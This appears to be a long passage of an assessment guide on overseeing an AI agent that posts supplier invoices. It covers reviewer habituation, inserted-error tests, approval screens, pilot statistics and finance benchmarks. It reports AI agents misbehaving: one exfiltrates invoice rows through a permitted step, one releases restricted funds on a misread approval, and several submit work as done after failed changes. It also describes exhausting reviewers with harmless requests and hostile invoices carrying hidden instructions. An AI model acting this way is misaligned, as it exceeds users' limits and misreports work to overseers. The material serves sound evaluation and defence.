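Time to approve needs the most careful interpretation because it can include time spent waiting in a queue. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews from 2025 by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Yet the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Most likely, the code waited longer in a queue and then got less attention. The manufacturer should therefore measure time to approve from when the reviewer opens the invoice.

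A low rejection rate is also weak evidence that reviewers are checking proposals. If 99% of an agent's proposals are correct, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%, and a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will approve 100%. The company can tell the two apart only by checking whether the incorrect proposals were rejected.

### What happens to people who supervise automation

*Beyond Lexical Metrics*, a 2026 study of code reviewers, cites early experiments in which people became worse at detecting signals during long periods of monitoring. It also cites the "cry-wolf effect," in which repeated false alarms make people less likely to respond to a real one. In 1983 Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets at the skills needed to take over. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*,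 argue that the same thing happens to people who approve the actions of AI agents. People also tend to check less because the system usually works (automation complacency) and to accept its suggestions even when they are wrong (automation bias), which makes the problem worse.

This older work concerned autopilots and control rooms, but the newest measurements agree with it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest, in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

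Anthropic compared people with an automated check that it sells, and the testers were not working on their own systems. A treasury employee handling real money would probably do better than the testers. But Anthropic's customers also approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary use.

Reviewers' confidence does not reliably show how well they are doing. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes faulty but still passed the visible checks. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better sign, as participants took an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes when they missed it.

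An obvious failure may not keep people alert for long, either. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they give a finance manager a reason not to assume that last month's near miss is still making anyone careful.

None of these studies tested people approving supplier payments. Invoices are easier to check than code in one respect, because a reviewer can usually determine the right amount from the order and receipt. But checking invoices is also more repetitive, which probably makes reviewers more complacent.

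### The hours that real review takes

Before testing the reviewers, an assessor can check whether they have enough time. Suppose the manufacturer puts the invoice, order and receipt on one screen, which cuts a review from three minutes to two. Reviewing all 20,000 invoices would still take about 667 hours a month, the work of more than four full-time employees. Two full-time reviewers would have less than a minute per invoice.

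Reviewing only the 20% that software flags as risky would take about 133 hours, which one person could do. But the reviewer never sees an error that the software fails to flag. The share of all errors caught is

caught = f × c

where f is the share of errors that the software flags and c is the share of flagged errors that the reviewer catches. If f is 90% and c is 75%, the company catches 67.5% of errors. If the software picked 20% of invoices at random, it would catch only 15%.

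Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At the manufacturer's volume, that difference would be 1,920 invoices, or 64 hours of review, a month.

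### Inserting errors on purpose

The most direct way to test reviewers is to give them proposals that the company knows are wrong, which Hsu and colleagues call habituation testing. In accounts payable, it could work like this:

1. Someone outside the review team writes wrong proposals, ideally modeled on real mistakes from the pilot.
2. A program mixes them into the reviewers' normal queue.
3. The runtime control blocks every test proposal, even if a reviewer approves it, so no money moves.
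4. The company counts how many the reviewers rejected or corrected, and then shows them what they missed.

Airports have long run similar tests. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real baggage, and at many airports screeners who miss too many must retrain and pass a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one airport caught 88% of the inserted threats. But screeners judged that 34% of a sample of these images had visible flaws or showed unrealistic scenarios. A fake invoice with an odd logo would likewise measure how well staff recognize tests.

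Suppose the manufacturer inserts 60 errors among a month's 4,000 flagged invoices, ten of each type, and reviewers catch 45.

| Inserted error | Caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Amount above the order | 10 |
| Duplicate invoice | 10 |
| Goods only partly received | 9 |
| Wrong supplier with a similar name | 8 |
| Service hours that nobody confirmed | 6 |
| Payment to a recently changed bank account | 2 |
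| Total | 45 of 60 |

The catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater, because a few reviewers made all 60 decisions and one careless person could account for many of the misses.

If 1% of the agent's proposals were wrong, it would make 200 errors a month. If software flagged 90% of those errors for review, a reviewer would miss 45 of the 180 flagged, and the other 20 would never be reviewed. The 65 uncaught errors would be worth about $260,000 at the average invoice value. The confidence interval for the catch rate gives a range of about 48 to 87 uncaught errors, or $190,000 to $350,000.

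The most dangerous result was that reviewers caught only two of the ten payments to changed accounts. They may have missed the others because the approval screen showed the supplier's name but not its account number. The manufacturer should treat this result as a failure despite the 75% average, add the account number and its change history to the screen, and repeat the test.

Testing only flagged invoices measures c but not f. To measure both, the company can insert some errors before the software decides what to flag. It should also count how many correct invoices reviewers reject, because a reviewer worried about a poor score could reject everything.

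Hsu and colleagues warn that these measurements need labor protections and safeguards against punitive use. Staff should know that the company runs tests, but not which invoices are tests. Neither the catch rate nor any of the log indicators has a field-tested pass mark, and researchers have not established whether the tests predict how people handle unusual cases in real work. The manufacturer will have to set its own minimum, preferably before it sees the results.

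### Fewer approvals, with better evidence

People seem to pay more attention when an approval involves a real decision. Anthropic's users rejected 3% of requests to run individual commands but 39% of the plans the agent presented. Part of the difference may be that people have stronger preferences about plans. Still, it may be better to ask a manager to decide about one disputed supplier account than to approve 50 routine matches.

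Too many approval requests can also lead people to stop reviewing them. Of 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved users who let the agent act without asking. The assessor should check whether the manufacturer's approval screen has an "approve all" button and how often staff use it.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to show how asking for more approvals could make a system less safe. When the system referred every action to a reviewer who could handle 25 requests before tiring, 57% of dangerous actions got through. When it referred 64% of actions, 42% got through. An attacker could exploit this weakness by burying one harmful request among many harmless ones. In accounts payable, that might mean sending dozens of slightly mismatched invoices before the fraudulent one. Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer would tire and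 did not test real people, so the exact figures mean little for a finance team.

The content of each approval request matters too. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about agents' proposals, including some in procurement. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies individual invoice rows into a file and asks to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

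| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe proposals approved | Safe proposals approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last gain, from the log to the statement of combined effect, may be due to chance. Half of the proposals in the study were unsafe, a far higher share than a payables clerk would see. People miss more of what they rarely encounter, so real reviewers might do worse even with the best screen.

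For the bearings invoice, a useful approval screen would show "Pay $3,600 to the account ending 4471, unchanged for three years, for 180 of the 200 bearings ordered." A conventional program, not the agent, should write this text from the company's records.

### Second approvers, phone calls and source documents

A second approver seems to offer a large improvement. If each reviewer independently caught 75% of errors, together they would catch

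1 − 0.25² ≈ 94%

But reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of error. Applying this formula separately to each row of the manufacturer's test gives an average combined catch rate of only 86%. Two reviewers who each catch 20% of changed bank accounts would together catch 36%.

Second reviewers may also make less effort when they know someone has already checked. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested this by having people search images for rare targets. Second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent significantly less time searching than the first inspectors did. When the marks were hidden, the study found no sign of reduced effort. In both cases, teams found more targets than people working alone, so a second check was still worthwhile. The manufacturer should hide the first approver's decision until the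 second approver has decided.

Someone reviewing an agent's proposal is much like an inspector who can see an earlier inspector's marks, which can influence their judgment. Forced inspection of the source document is meant to reduce that influence. Before seeing the agent's figure, the reviewer must open the invoice, work out the amount to pay from the order and receipt, and enter it. If the reviewer only had to click to open the file, the click would become another reflex. Even careful inspection cannot detect a forged invoice that agrees with the company's records.

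Calling the supplier provides evidence from outside those records. *The 2026 Payments Fraud Outlook*, from the Association for Financial Professionals, describes a case in which a criminal broke into a supplier's real email account and used it to request new bank details. Checking the sender's address would not have exposed the fraud. Criminals sometimes telephone as well, according to Finextra's *New treasury pro survey shows fraud's penetration into US financial services*, so staff should make the call themselves, using the number on file.

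The table compares the time each remedy would take at the manufacturer. It assumes 4,000 flagged invoices and 100 bank-account changes a month.

| Remedy | Hours a month | Most useful against | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review only flagged invoices | 133, instead of 667 | Overloaded reviewers | Errors the software does not flag |
| Second approver who cannot see the first decision | 133 more | One person's oversight | Evidence that fools both people |
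| Call to the supplier about each changed account | 17 | Forged bank details | Inflated or duplicate invoices |
| Entering the amount from the documents, at 30 extra seconds each | 33 more | Accepting the agent's figure unread | Forged documents that match the records |

The calls are the most worthwhile measure because they take the least time and address the error that reviewers caught least often. The company should make them for every changed account, including those the software does not flag. It could reserve the second approver for large payments and unusual services. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long unbroken runs of approvals.

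### When fixed limits are safer than an approver

Anthropic's experiment supports Hsu and colleagues' view that a well-designed T4 deployment may be safer than a T3 deployment with an unreliable person as its fallback. The company's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

Among real coding sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

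The claim compares a good T4 design with a bad T3 one. A company could also improve the T3 deployment, starting with the handoff from agent to person. Hsu and colleagues would measure whether the agent asks for help at the right time, how long someone takes to respond and take proper control, and what the agent does in the meantime. If the manufacturer's agent refers a suspicious invoice at 5 p.m. on Friday, waiting until Monday is harmless as long as the agent stops processing that supplier's other invoices.

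Switching to a safe state cannot recover money already sent, so fixed limits work best where the company can check payments against independent records and afford the largest loss the limits allow.

Some of the manufacturer's payments meet those conditions. A conventional program that pays matched goods invoices to verified accounts, under the $100,000 daily cap, may well be safer than an employee who releases a $9 million run at six seconds per payment. But only a small share of the invoices fit under the cap.

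Someone has to ask the manager who received the work about a service invoice, and the supplier about a changed bank account, because the company's records don't contain the facts needed to approve these payments. The manufacturer should keep a human approver for them and give that person enough time to ask.

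## How much testing a pilot must show

Even good reviewers miss some of an agent's errors, so a company also needs to know how many errors the agent makes. The manufacturer's main evidence is its pilot of 500 payments, none of which were wrong. This good result supports a weaker claim than most people would expect.

### What 500 clean payments prove

Suppose a share p of all payments is wrong and each payment is independent of the others. The chance that n payments in a row are all correct is

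(1 − p)ⁿ

An agent with a fairly high error rate can get through a short trial by luck. To set an upper limit on p, statisticians usually look for the error rate at which such luck would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 500 payments without an error put the 95% upper bound on the error rate at 3/500, or 0.6%. At 20,000 invoices a month, that would be up to 120 wrong payments, worth $480,000 before any recoveries. The true rate may be much lower, but the pilot is too small to show it. A single wrong payment among the 500 would have raised the bound to about 0.95%.

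| Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong payments a month at that rate | Clean cases needed | Time at 500 a month | Time at full volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 300 | 18 days | Under a day |
| 0.6% | 120 | 500 | 1 month | Half a working day |
| 0.1% | 20 | 3,000 | 6 months | 3 working days |
| 0.01% | 2 | 30,000 | 5 years | 6 weeks |

Even a good agent will often fail a test that requires a perfect record. An agent with a true error rate of exactly 0.01% would have only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 cases without an error. An agent with a tenth of that error rate would still make at least one error about a quarter of the time.

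The company should therefore set the standard separately for each action. A bound of 0.1% may be enough for posting, because clerks can reverse a wrong entry before the payment run, but 0.01% is a more sensible target for releasing payments. The company could allow a few errors by testing more cases. For example, up to 12 wrong postings in 20,000 independent cases would still keep the bound below 0.1%.

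### Why the pilot is weaker than its sample size

The rule of three assumes that each case is a separate test, but invoices from one supplier tend to succeed or fail together. If the agent can read a supplier's layout once, it can probably read it 12 times. A standard correction for this is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the average number of invoices per supplier and r measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the manufacturer's 500 invoices came from 40 suppliers and r were 0.5, they would be worth only about 74 independent cases. The upper bound would rise to about 4%, or 800 wrong payments a month.

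The bound also applies only to the kinds of invoice in the sample. If the project team left out types that make up 15% of production invoices, the pilot provides no evidence about 3,000 invoices a month. A random sample of all incoming invoices would fix this for common types. The company should count results for each rarer type separately, and would need about 300 cases of each without an error to support a bound of 1%.

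The company has to test for fraud with its own forged documents. Random sampling doesn't help, because a criminal chooses which invoice to send.

### Why accuracy at each step misleads

A vendor may quote a high accuracy for one step, such as reading the total on an invoice. The manufacturer's agent has to complete eight steps: read the invoice, identify the supplier, find the order, find the receipt, compare them, choose an account, post the entry and propose the payment. If each step is 95% accurate and errors are independent, the share of invoices with no error at all is

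0.95⁸ ≈ 66%

About 6,700 of the 20,000 monthly invoices would then contain at least one error. For 99% of invoices to have no errors, each step would need to be about 99.87% accurate.

The real figure could be better, because a later step may catch an earlier mistake. For example, a misread total will usually fail the match. Other errors may go undetected, as when the agent chooses the wrong supplier and then finds an order from that supplier that happens to fit. The assessor should therefore measure the final result, which is whether the agent recorded the right amount as owed to the right supplier, once, in the right account.

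Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *FinBalance*, found a large gap of this kind. They gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts, and asked them to write journal entries and a balance sheet. For one model, DeepSeek Chat, the balance sheet was right 47.3% of the time when ordinary software added up the model's entries, but only 6.7% of the time when the model produced it itself.

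### Reliability as something separate from accuracy

Two agents can have the same accuracy but very different risks. One might fail on every handwritten invoice, which a clerk can take over, while the other might fail at random. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Hsu and colleagues draw on that work and also call for tests of boundary detection and recovery. The examples in the table are invented.

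| Property | How to measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task several times. If a share s of runs succeeds, the score is (2s − 1)², averaged over tasks | Four correct postings in five runs score 0.36 |
| Robustness | Accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, up to 1 | 96% normally and 84% during faults gives 0.875 |
| Predictability | 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure) | 90% confidence in a wrong posting gives a score of 0.19 for that case |
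| Safety | 1 minus the share of tasks that break a rule times their average severity | Violations in 2% of tasks, at severity 0.5, give 0.99 |
| Boundary detection | Share of out-of-scope cases in which the agent halts, refuses or hands over | It hands over 48 of 50 euro invoices |
| Recovery | Share of faults from which it recovers, and the time to reach a safe state | It resumes after 45 of 50 outages without losing an invoice |

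An agent that gets the same invoice wrong every time has a perfect consistency score, so consistency is useful only alongside accuracy. The safety score of 0.99 in the example looks excellent, but a 2% violation rate would mean 400 violations a month at the manufacturer's volume. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score and treat any decline in it as a hard constraint.

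The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the latest including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models did general research tasks and simulated airline customer service, repeating each task five times. Reliability improved much less than accuracy over those two years. Most models handled failed tools and changed data formats well, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. In customer service, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

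Neither set of tasks involves supplier invoices, and the customer service results come from only 26 tasks, so the measures are more useful to the manufacturer than the scores are. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organizations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent out of a pilot, but they do not say what the minimums should be.

### What current models score on finance and procurement tasks

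Exam results were an early sign of progress. In 2023, GPT-4 averaged 85.1% across four professional accounting certification exams when given worked examples. Newer benchmarks use longer tasks that are closer to real work.

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 160 tasks set in ten invented companies, each frozen at month-end. The agents have access to accounting software, spreadsheets and documents. Accountants wrote an average of 13.7 pass-or-fail criteria per task. In July 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of them. It scored 59.4% on reconciliation and 58.6% on data entry, which includes posting supplier bills.

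Fully correct work was much rarer. With eight attempts at each task, no model got more than 21.5% of the tasks fully right even once, or more than 2.6% fully right every time. Mercor, the company behind the benchmark, has since updated it. The current leaderboard, in its *APEX Benchmarks*, has Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%, effectively a tie given margins of error of nearly five points. The new version has 100 tasks and averages four runs instead of three, so the rise since July is only a rough guide to progress. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, the best models still complete only a small share of tasks fully on the first try.

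These scores are not error rates for ordinary invoices, because Benchek and colleagues kept tasks on which three leading models had done badly and left out any that required asking a person a question. Mercor also sells training data to AI developers, and its partner Ramp has its own accounting agent.

*Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) presents a procurement benchmark of 300 tasks in Odoo, a widely used business system. The tasks cover purchasing, stock and manufacturing. For example, an agent might have to fill several customers' orders on time at the lowest cost while following rules about suppliers and deadlines.

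| Benchmark and date of scores | Models | Main result | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor, late 2026 | Current leading models | Best met 71.5% of criteria | No breakdown |
| Benchek and colleagues, July 2026 | Nine leading models of the time | Best met 56.4% of criteria | Wrong basis, source or authorization, despite finding the right documents |
| Tumpati and colleagues, June 2026 | Six, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash | Best got 46% of balance sheets exactly right | Entries tied to the wrong documents, and wrong totals |
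| Rana and Ivanov, May 2026 | Five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | All rules followed in 25.9% of trials, and the best possible plan found in 17.4% | Breaking explicit rules |

The errors are more informative than the rankings. In one task in the July accounting tests, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money. An agent in accounts payable could similarly mistake a friendly email for an approval. Of the 74 failures the researchers classified, most were errors of reasoning and none came from misusing a tool.

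In a smaller set of balance sheet test cases used for extra experiments, 52% of entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions to cite correctly reduced this share by only 1.4 percentage points. Such an entry would look right in the manufacturer's ledger, but an auditor who tried to trace it would be led to the wrong documents.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, tested two situations that pilots often miss. Their results, published in November, come from 15 models small enough to run on one high-end computer, so leading models may do much better. In the first situation, a correction arrived partway through a task. Ten models had succeeded on each of two finance and procurement tasks when given the final information from the start. When that information arrived as a correction instead, 13 of those 20 successes became failures. Each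 model ran only once per condition, so some of these failures may be chance.

In the second situation, the system gave an unclear reply after the agent tried to make a change. In 235 of 310 such cases, the agent did not successfully check what had happened or retry. When the change had not gone through, none of these agents completed the task, and most submitted their work anyway. A payables agent that did this would report an invoice as posted when it was missing from the ledger.

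### When fixed rules do better

Comparing agents only with each other can hide that cheaper software would do the job. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, invented a set of Brazilian companies, generated a year of books for each, planted errors and measured each audit method in money. They counted a missed error as the expected tax penalty and a false alarm as R$250 (Brazilian reais) of staff time.

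With clean scans, the best agent's mistakes cost R$5,699 per company, against R$108 for a strong set of fixed rules. With poor scans, the gap was narrower, at R$5,986 against R$4,937. In a later round, adding an agent to the rules found nine more real errors but raised 123 false alarms. It was cheaper to have the model only transcribe each page and to use the rules for checking.

The researchers, who work for the software company Avenza Cloud, call their results exploratory because a check on their scoring failed in the later round. The results still support an arrangement the manufacturer is already considering, in which a model reads invoices and a conventional program decides whether they match.

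Fixed rules also have weaknesses. In one test, the agent found all 15 delivery stamps that spelled out the month, while the rules missed every one because they expected a different date format. The manufacturer should test its own rules and the agent on the same invoices, and use the agent only for the steps where it does better.

### What one vendor's own study measured

A case study from Zafin, a financial technology firm, shows what companies can and cannot learn from a vendor's production results. In October 2026, Daya and colleagues described how Zafin's agents worked on 49 feature requests for two of the firm's own banking products. None of the work involved an invoice or a payment. The agents followed a fixed sequence of steps for each request, and staff could review the work at intake, planning and completion.

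| | Pricing product | Deal negotiation product | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| Estimated effort saved | 38% | 76% | 53% |
| Average human interventions per request | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

The savings are estimates. Developers judged how long each request would have taken without the agents, and their team leaders checked the figures. Nobody did the same work without agents for comparison, and the study did not measure the quality or maintainability of the code. Zafin was also changing its agent platform during the two months covered. The paper reports that access controls and audit trails stayed intact, but it gives no count of the actions those controls blocked.

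The authors all work for Zafin and have an interest in showing that the platform works, but they acknowledge most of these limits and call the results descriptive, not causal. The count of human interventions is probably the most useful figure, because it does not depend on guessing what would have happened otherwise. The manufacturer could likewise count interventions per 100 invoices. To measure savings, it could randomly assign invoices to clerks working with or without the agent, time both groups and have someone check the results without knowing which group produced them.

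### Shadow running

Shadow running is the cheapest way to collect thousands of realistic cases. The agent processes live invoices while staff do the work as usual, and only the staff's decisions take effect. At full volume, the manufacturer would collect 30,000 cases in about six weeks, including at least one month-end. The agent needs only read access, and clerks should not see its answers until they have finished their own work.

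Staff make mistakes too, so when the agent and a clerk give different answers, either may be wrong. A reviewer who cannot see which answer came from the agent should settle each case. If the answers differed on 2% of 30,000 invoices, the reviewer would have 600 cases to settle, which would take 100 hours at ten minutes each.

The agent and staff may agree and both be wrong because they relied on the same incorrect receipt, so the company should check a random sample of the cases where they agreed. Even if it found no errors in 300 of these cases, the upper bound on the shared error rate would be 1%. Shadow running can therefore support a claimed error rate of 0.01% only for errors that staff would have avoided, unless someone checks every case against independent evidence.

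Shadow running cannot test how the agent handles a failed posting, because the agent never posts anything. It may not test how the agent handles fraud either, because the live invoices may include none. Both tests need a copy of the accounting system with its own logins and no connection to the bank.

### The test plan

Hsu and colleagues recommend a balanced set of tests, including routine work, cases near the edge of the agent's scope, hostile documents, stale data and late handoffs to people. They also recommend recording what the tests did not cover. The manufacturer's plan could include the following.

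| Test | What the company does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Resubmits paid invoices with a new number, date or layout | None posts a second time |
| False suppliers | Sends invoices from invented companies, some with names close to real ones | None posts, and a clerk gets each case |
| Changed bank details | Sends letters and invoices with new account numbers, some with hidden instructions | The supplier record stays the same, and the vendor master manager gets the request |
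| Missing receipts | Deletes a warehouse record, or corrects one after the agent has started | The agent holds the invoice or uses the corrected count |
| Outages | Cuts the connection just before or just after a posting takes effect | The agent checks the ledger before retrying, and each invoice posts once |
| Month-end volume | Sends 84 invoices an hour, three times the average | No invoice is lost or posted twice |
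| Requests outside scope | Sends euro invoices, bills without an order and requests to raise the agent's limit | The agent stops and hands over the case |

The outage test needs to cut the connection both before and after a posting goes through. If the company only cuts it afterwards, an agent that always assumes success will pass. The volume test may expose a badly set limit as well as a fault in the agent. With the manufacturer's usual limit of 60 postings an hour, the queue would grow by 24 invoices every hour.

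The test of out-of-scope requests should also include some unusual invoices that the agent is supposed to handle. Otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by refusing everything. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build useful agents, takes a similar approach to screening supplier invoices. It scores the share of faulty invoices caught separately from overall accuracy, because missed faults are the costly errors. It also withholds every example of several fault types from the builder. The manufacturer should likewise withhold some of its fake invoices from the vendor and the project team, who might otherwise tune the agent to those invoices.

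A conventional program gives the same answer to the same input, so it may need only a few test cases on either side of each limit, such as invoices for $10,000.00 and $10,000.01. The agent's behavior varies, so it needs many more cases and several runs of each. Even if it passed 50 out of 50 tests with changed bank details, its true failure rate could still be as high as 6%, which is one reason to keep the fixed check and the call to the supplier.

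The manufacturer should also test its scoring. Rana and Ivanov cite a finding that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in one well-known benchmark because the scoring accepted empty answers. They therefore ran a do-nothing agent and a known correct solution through all 300 of their own tasks. The do-nothing agent scored zero every time, and the correct solution got full marks. The manufacturer can run the same check in an afternoon.

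### Why a high average is not enough

Suppose the manufacturer runs its tests and gets these results.

| Test | Cases | Agent handled correctly | Errors that got past every control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoices | 1,000 | 996 | 4 wrong cost centers |
| Duplicates | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| False suppliers | 50 | 49 | 0 |
| Changed bank details | 50 | 47 | 0 |
| Missing receipts | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Outages | 50 | 44 | 2 duplicate postings |
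| Requests outside scope | 50 | 48 | 0 |
| Total | 1,300 | 1,284 (98.8%) | 6 |

The 98.8% average depends mostly on how many easy invoices the company included in the test. If the company added 1,000 ordinary invoices and the agent's accuracy on ordinary invoices stayed the same, the average would rise to 99.1%, but the agent would be no safer.

The last column is more useful. The agent tried to use the wrong account in three of the bank-detail tests, and the fixed check stopped it each time. Those attempts are a reason to investigate, but the deployment as a whole worked. In the outage tests, two invoices posted twice, and staff who spend six seconds on each invoice before releasing a payment run could easily pay both copies. If the company has made duplicate postings a blocking condition, the agent cannot go into production until someone fixes the cause and repeats the test with new cases.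 The four wrong cost centers do not need to block the move to production, because a clerk can correct them.

Hsu and colleagues advise setting such floors before the tests begin and reporting each measure separately. A company that waits for the results will be tempted to decide that whatever failed was unimportant. But too many floors can block a sound agent by chance. With 20 independent floors and a 5% chance of missing each one by accident, a sound agent would miss at least one about 64% of the time. Floors should cover only the few failures that could cause serious loss, and the company can track the rest as ordinary measures.

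### Who ran the tests

How much to trust a test depends on whether the vendor, the company or an outsider ran it. Hsu and colleagues divide the evidence behind an Agent Reliability Profile into three levels.

| Level | What happens | What the company can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Asserted | The company compiles its documents and settings, but nobody runs the agent | This is what we believe we have installed |
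| 2, Validated | The company tests the agent in its own environment | No critical control failed under the conditions we tested |
| 3, Verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the same tests | Someone outside the company found the same |

A company may have better evidence for some parts of its claim than for others. The Profile therefore gives a level to each of four parts: the autonomy tier (T), the operational design domain (O), the actions (A) and the control envelope (C). The headline level is the lowest of the four:

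headline level = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)

Suppose an outside firm has tested which actions the manufacturer's login permits, which puts that part at Level 3. The company has tested its handoffs and controls itself, for Level 2, but has only written down which invoices are in scope, for Level 1. Its headline level is

min(2, 1, 3, 2) = 1

Running the out-of-scope tests would raise it to 2. The minimum rule prevents the company from using one strong outside report to make up for an untested part. But it also gives a company with three verified parts the same overall level as one with none, so the assessor should ask for all four levels.

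Another label shows that an independent assessor has also run the agent in a shared test environment, so that companies can compare results. Hsu and colleagues keep this label separate from the three levels because a shared environment may differ from a company's own. They say the method needs more development.

The levels do not set a minimum number of cases. An independent assessor's test of 50 invoices would provide less evidence about rare errors than a company's own careful check of 30,000. For posting clean matches, Level 2 with a large sample is probably enough, because staff still release the payments and clerks can reverse mistakes. Before letting an agent release payments itself, the manufacturer should want a large sample and Level 3 on all four parts.

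## Deciding to scale, releasing in stages and withdrawing autonomy

Evidence that justifies letting an agent post invoices may not justify letting it release payments, so an assessor should expect to approve some permissions and refuse others. A one-page form records the specific evidence for each part of that decision.

| Criterion | Evidence the assessor demands | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Written claim | Signed page naming the deployment, its scope, and its permitted and prohibited actions | Blocks |
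| Owners | Names, an out-of-hours stop, and the history of the latest threshold change | Blocks |
| Login and rights | Full export of rights, with no shared login and no forbidden pair | Blocks |
| Runtime check | Failed attempts to bypass it, and refusals when its data sources are offline | Blocks |
| Records | 25 payments rebuilt from stored records | Blocks if authority, approval or execution is missing; otherwise fix in production |
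| Serious faults | Tests with duplicates, false suppliers, changed accounts and outages | Blocks if a serious error gets past every control |
| Route back | A tested reversal for each action, and a possible loss within the limit | Narrows: a person carries out that action |
| Error rate | Enough checked cases of each invoice type | Narrows to the types with enough cases |
| Human review | Share of inserted errors that reviewers catch, by type | Narrows: no action may depend on that review alone |
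| Return to manual work | A timed rehearsal | Narrows to the volume that staff can take back |
| False blocks and queues | Counts for each rule, and the age of open exceptions | Fix in production |

A blocking failure keeps the agent out of live work until someone fixes the problem and repeats the test. A narrowing failure lets the company go ahead with a smaller claim. The company can fix problems in production that waste staff time but cannot send money to the wrong place. Each still needs a named person and a deadline.

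### Why a weighted total is unsafe

A committee with eleven results in front of it may want to combine them into one score. Suppose login and rights count for 10% of the total and the pass mark is 80. An agent that gets 0 for its rights and 95 for everything else scores

0.10 × 0 + 0.90 × 95 = 85.5

It passes, even though its login can change a supplier's account and then pay into it.

Giving rights more weight does not solve this. For a zero on one criterion to guarantee a fail, that criterion would need more than 20% of the total. The form has six blocking criteria, so their weights would have to add up to more than 120%, which is impossible. Raising the pass mark to 90 would reduce the weight each one needs to a little over 10%, but an agent with full marks on all six and 70 on the rest would then score about 88 and fail, perhaps because of slow queues.

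A strong result on one of these criteria cannot make up for a weak result on another. Excellent records, for example, do not stop a payment to a criminal. Hsu and colleagues therefore check their pass-or-fail minimums before calculating any graded result. COSO expects organizations to rely increasingly on a separate tolerance for each of several measures, such as accuracy, data leakage and cybersecurity. A total score can still help a team decide what to fix first.

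### The manufacturer's completed form

At the end of its pilot, the manufacturer fails five of the six blocking criteria and has not tested the sixth. Suppose it spends four months on repairs and tests, including six weeks of shadow running, and then completes the form again.

| Criterion | End of pilot | Four months later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written claim | None | Signed T3 claim for posting | Pass |
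| Owners | Failed all three tests | Named people, and a stop within 15 minutes on a Sunday | Pass |
| Login and rights | AP-LINK, with all five forbidden pairs | Own login, five rights, no forbidden pair | Pass |
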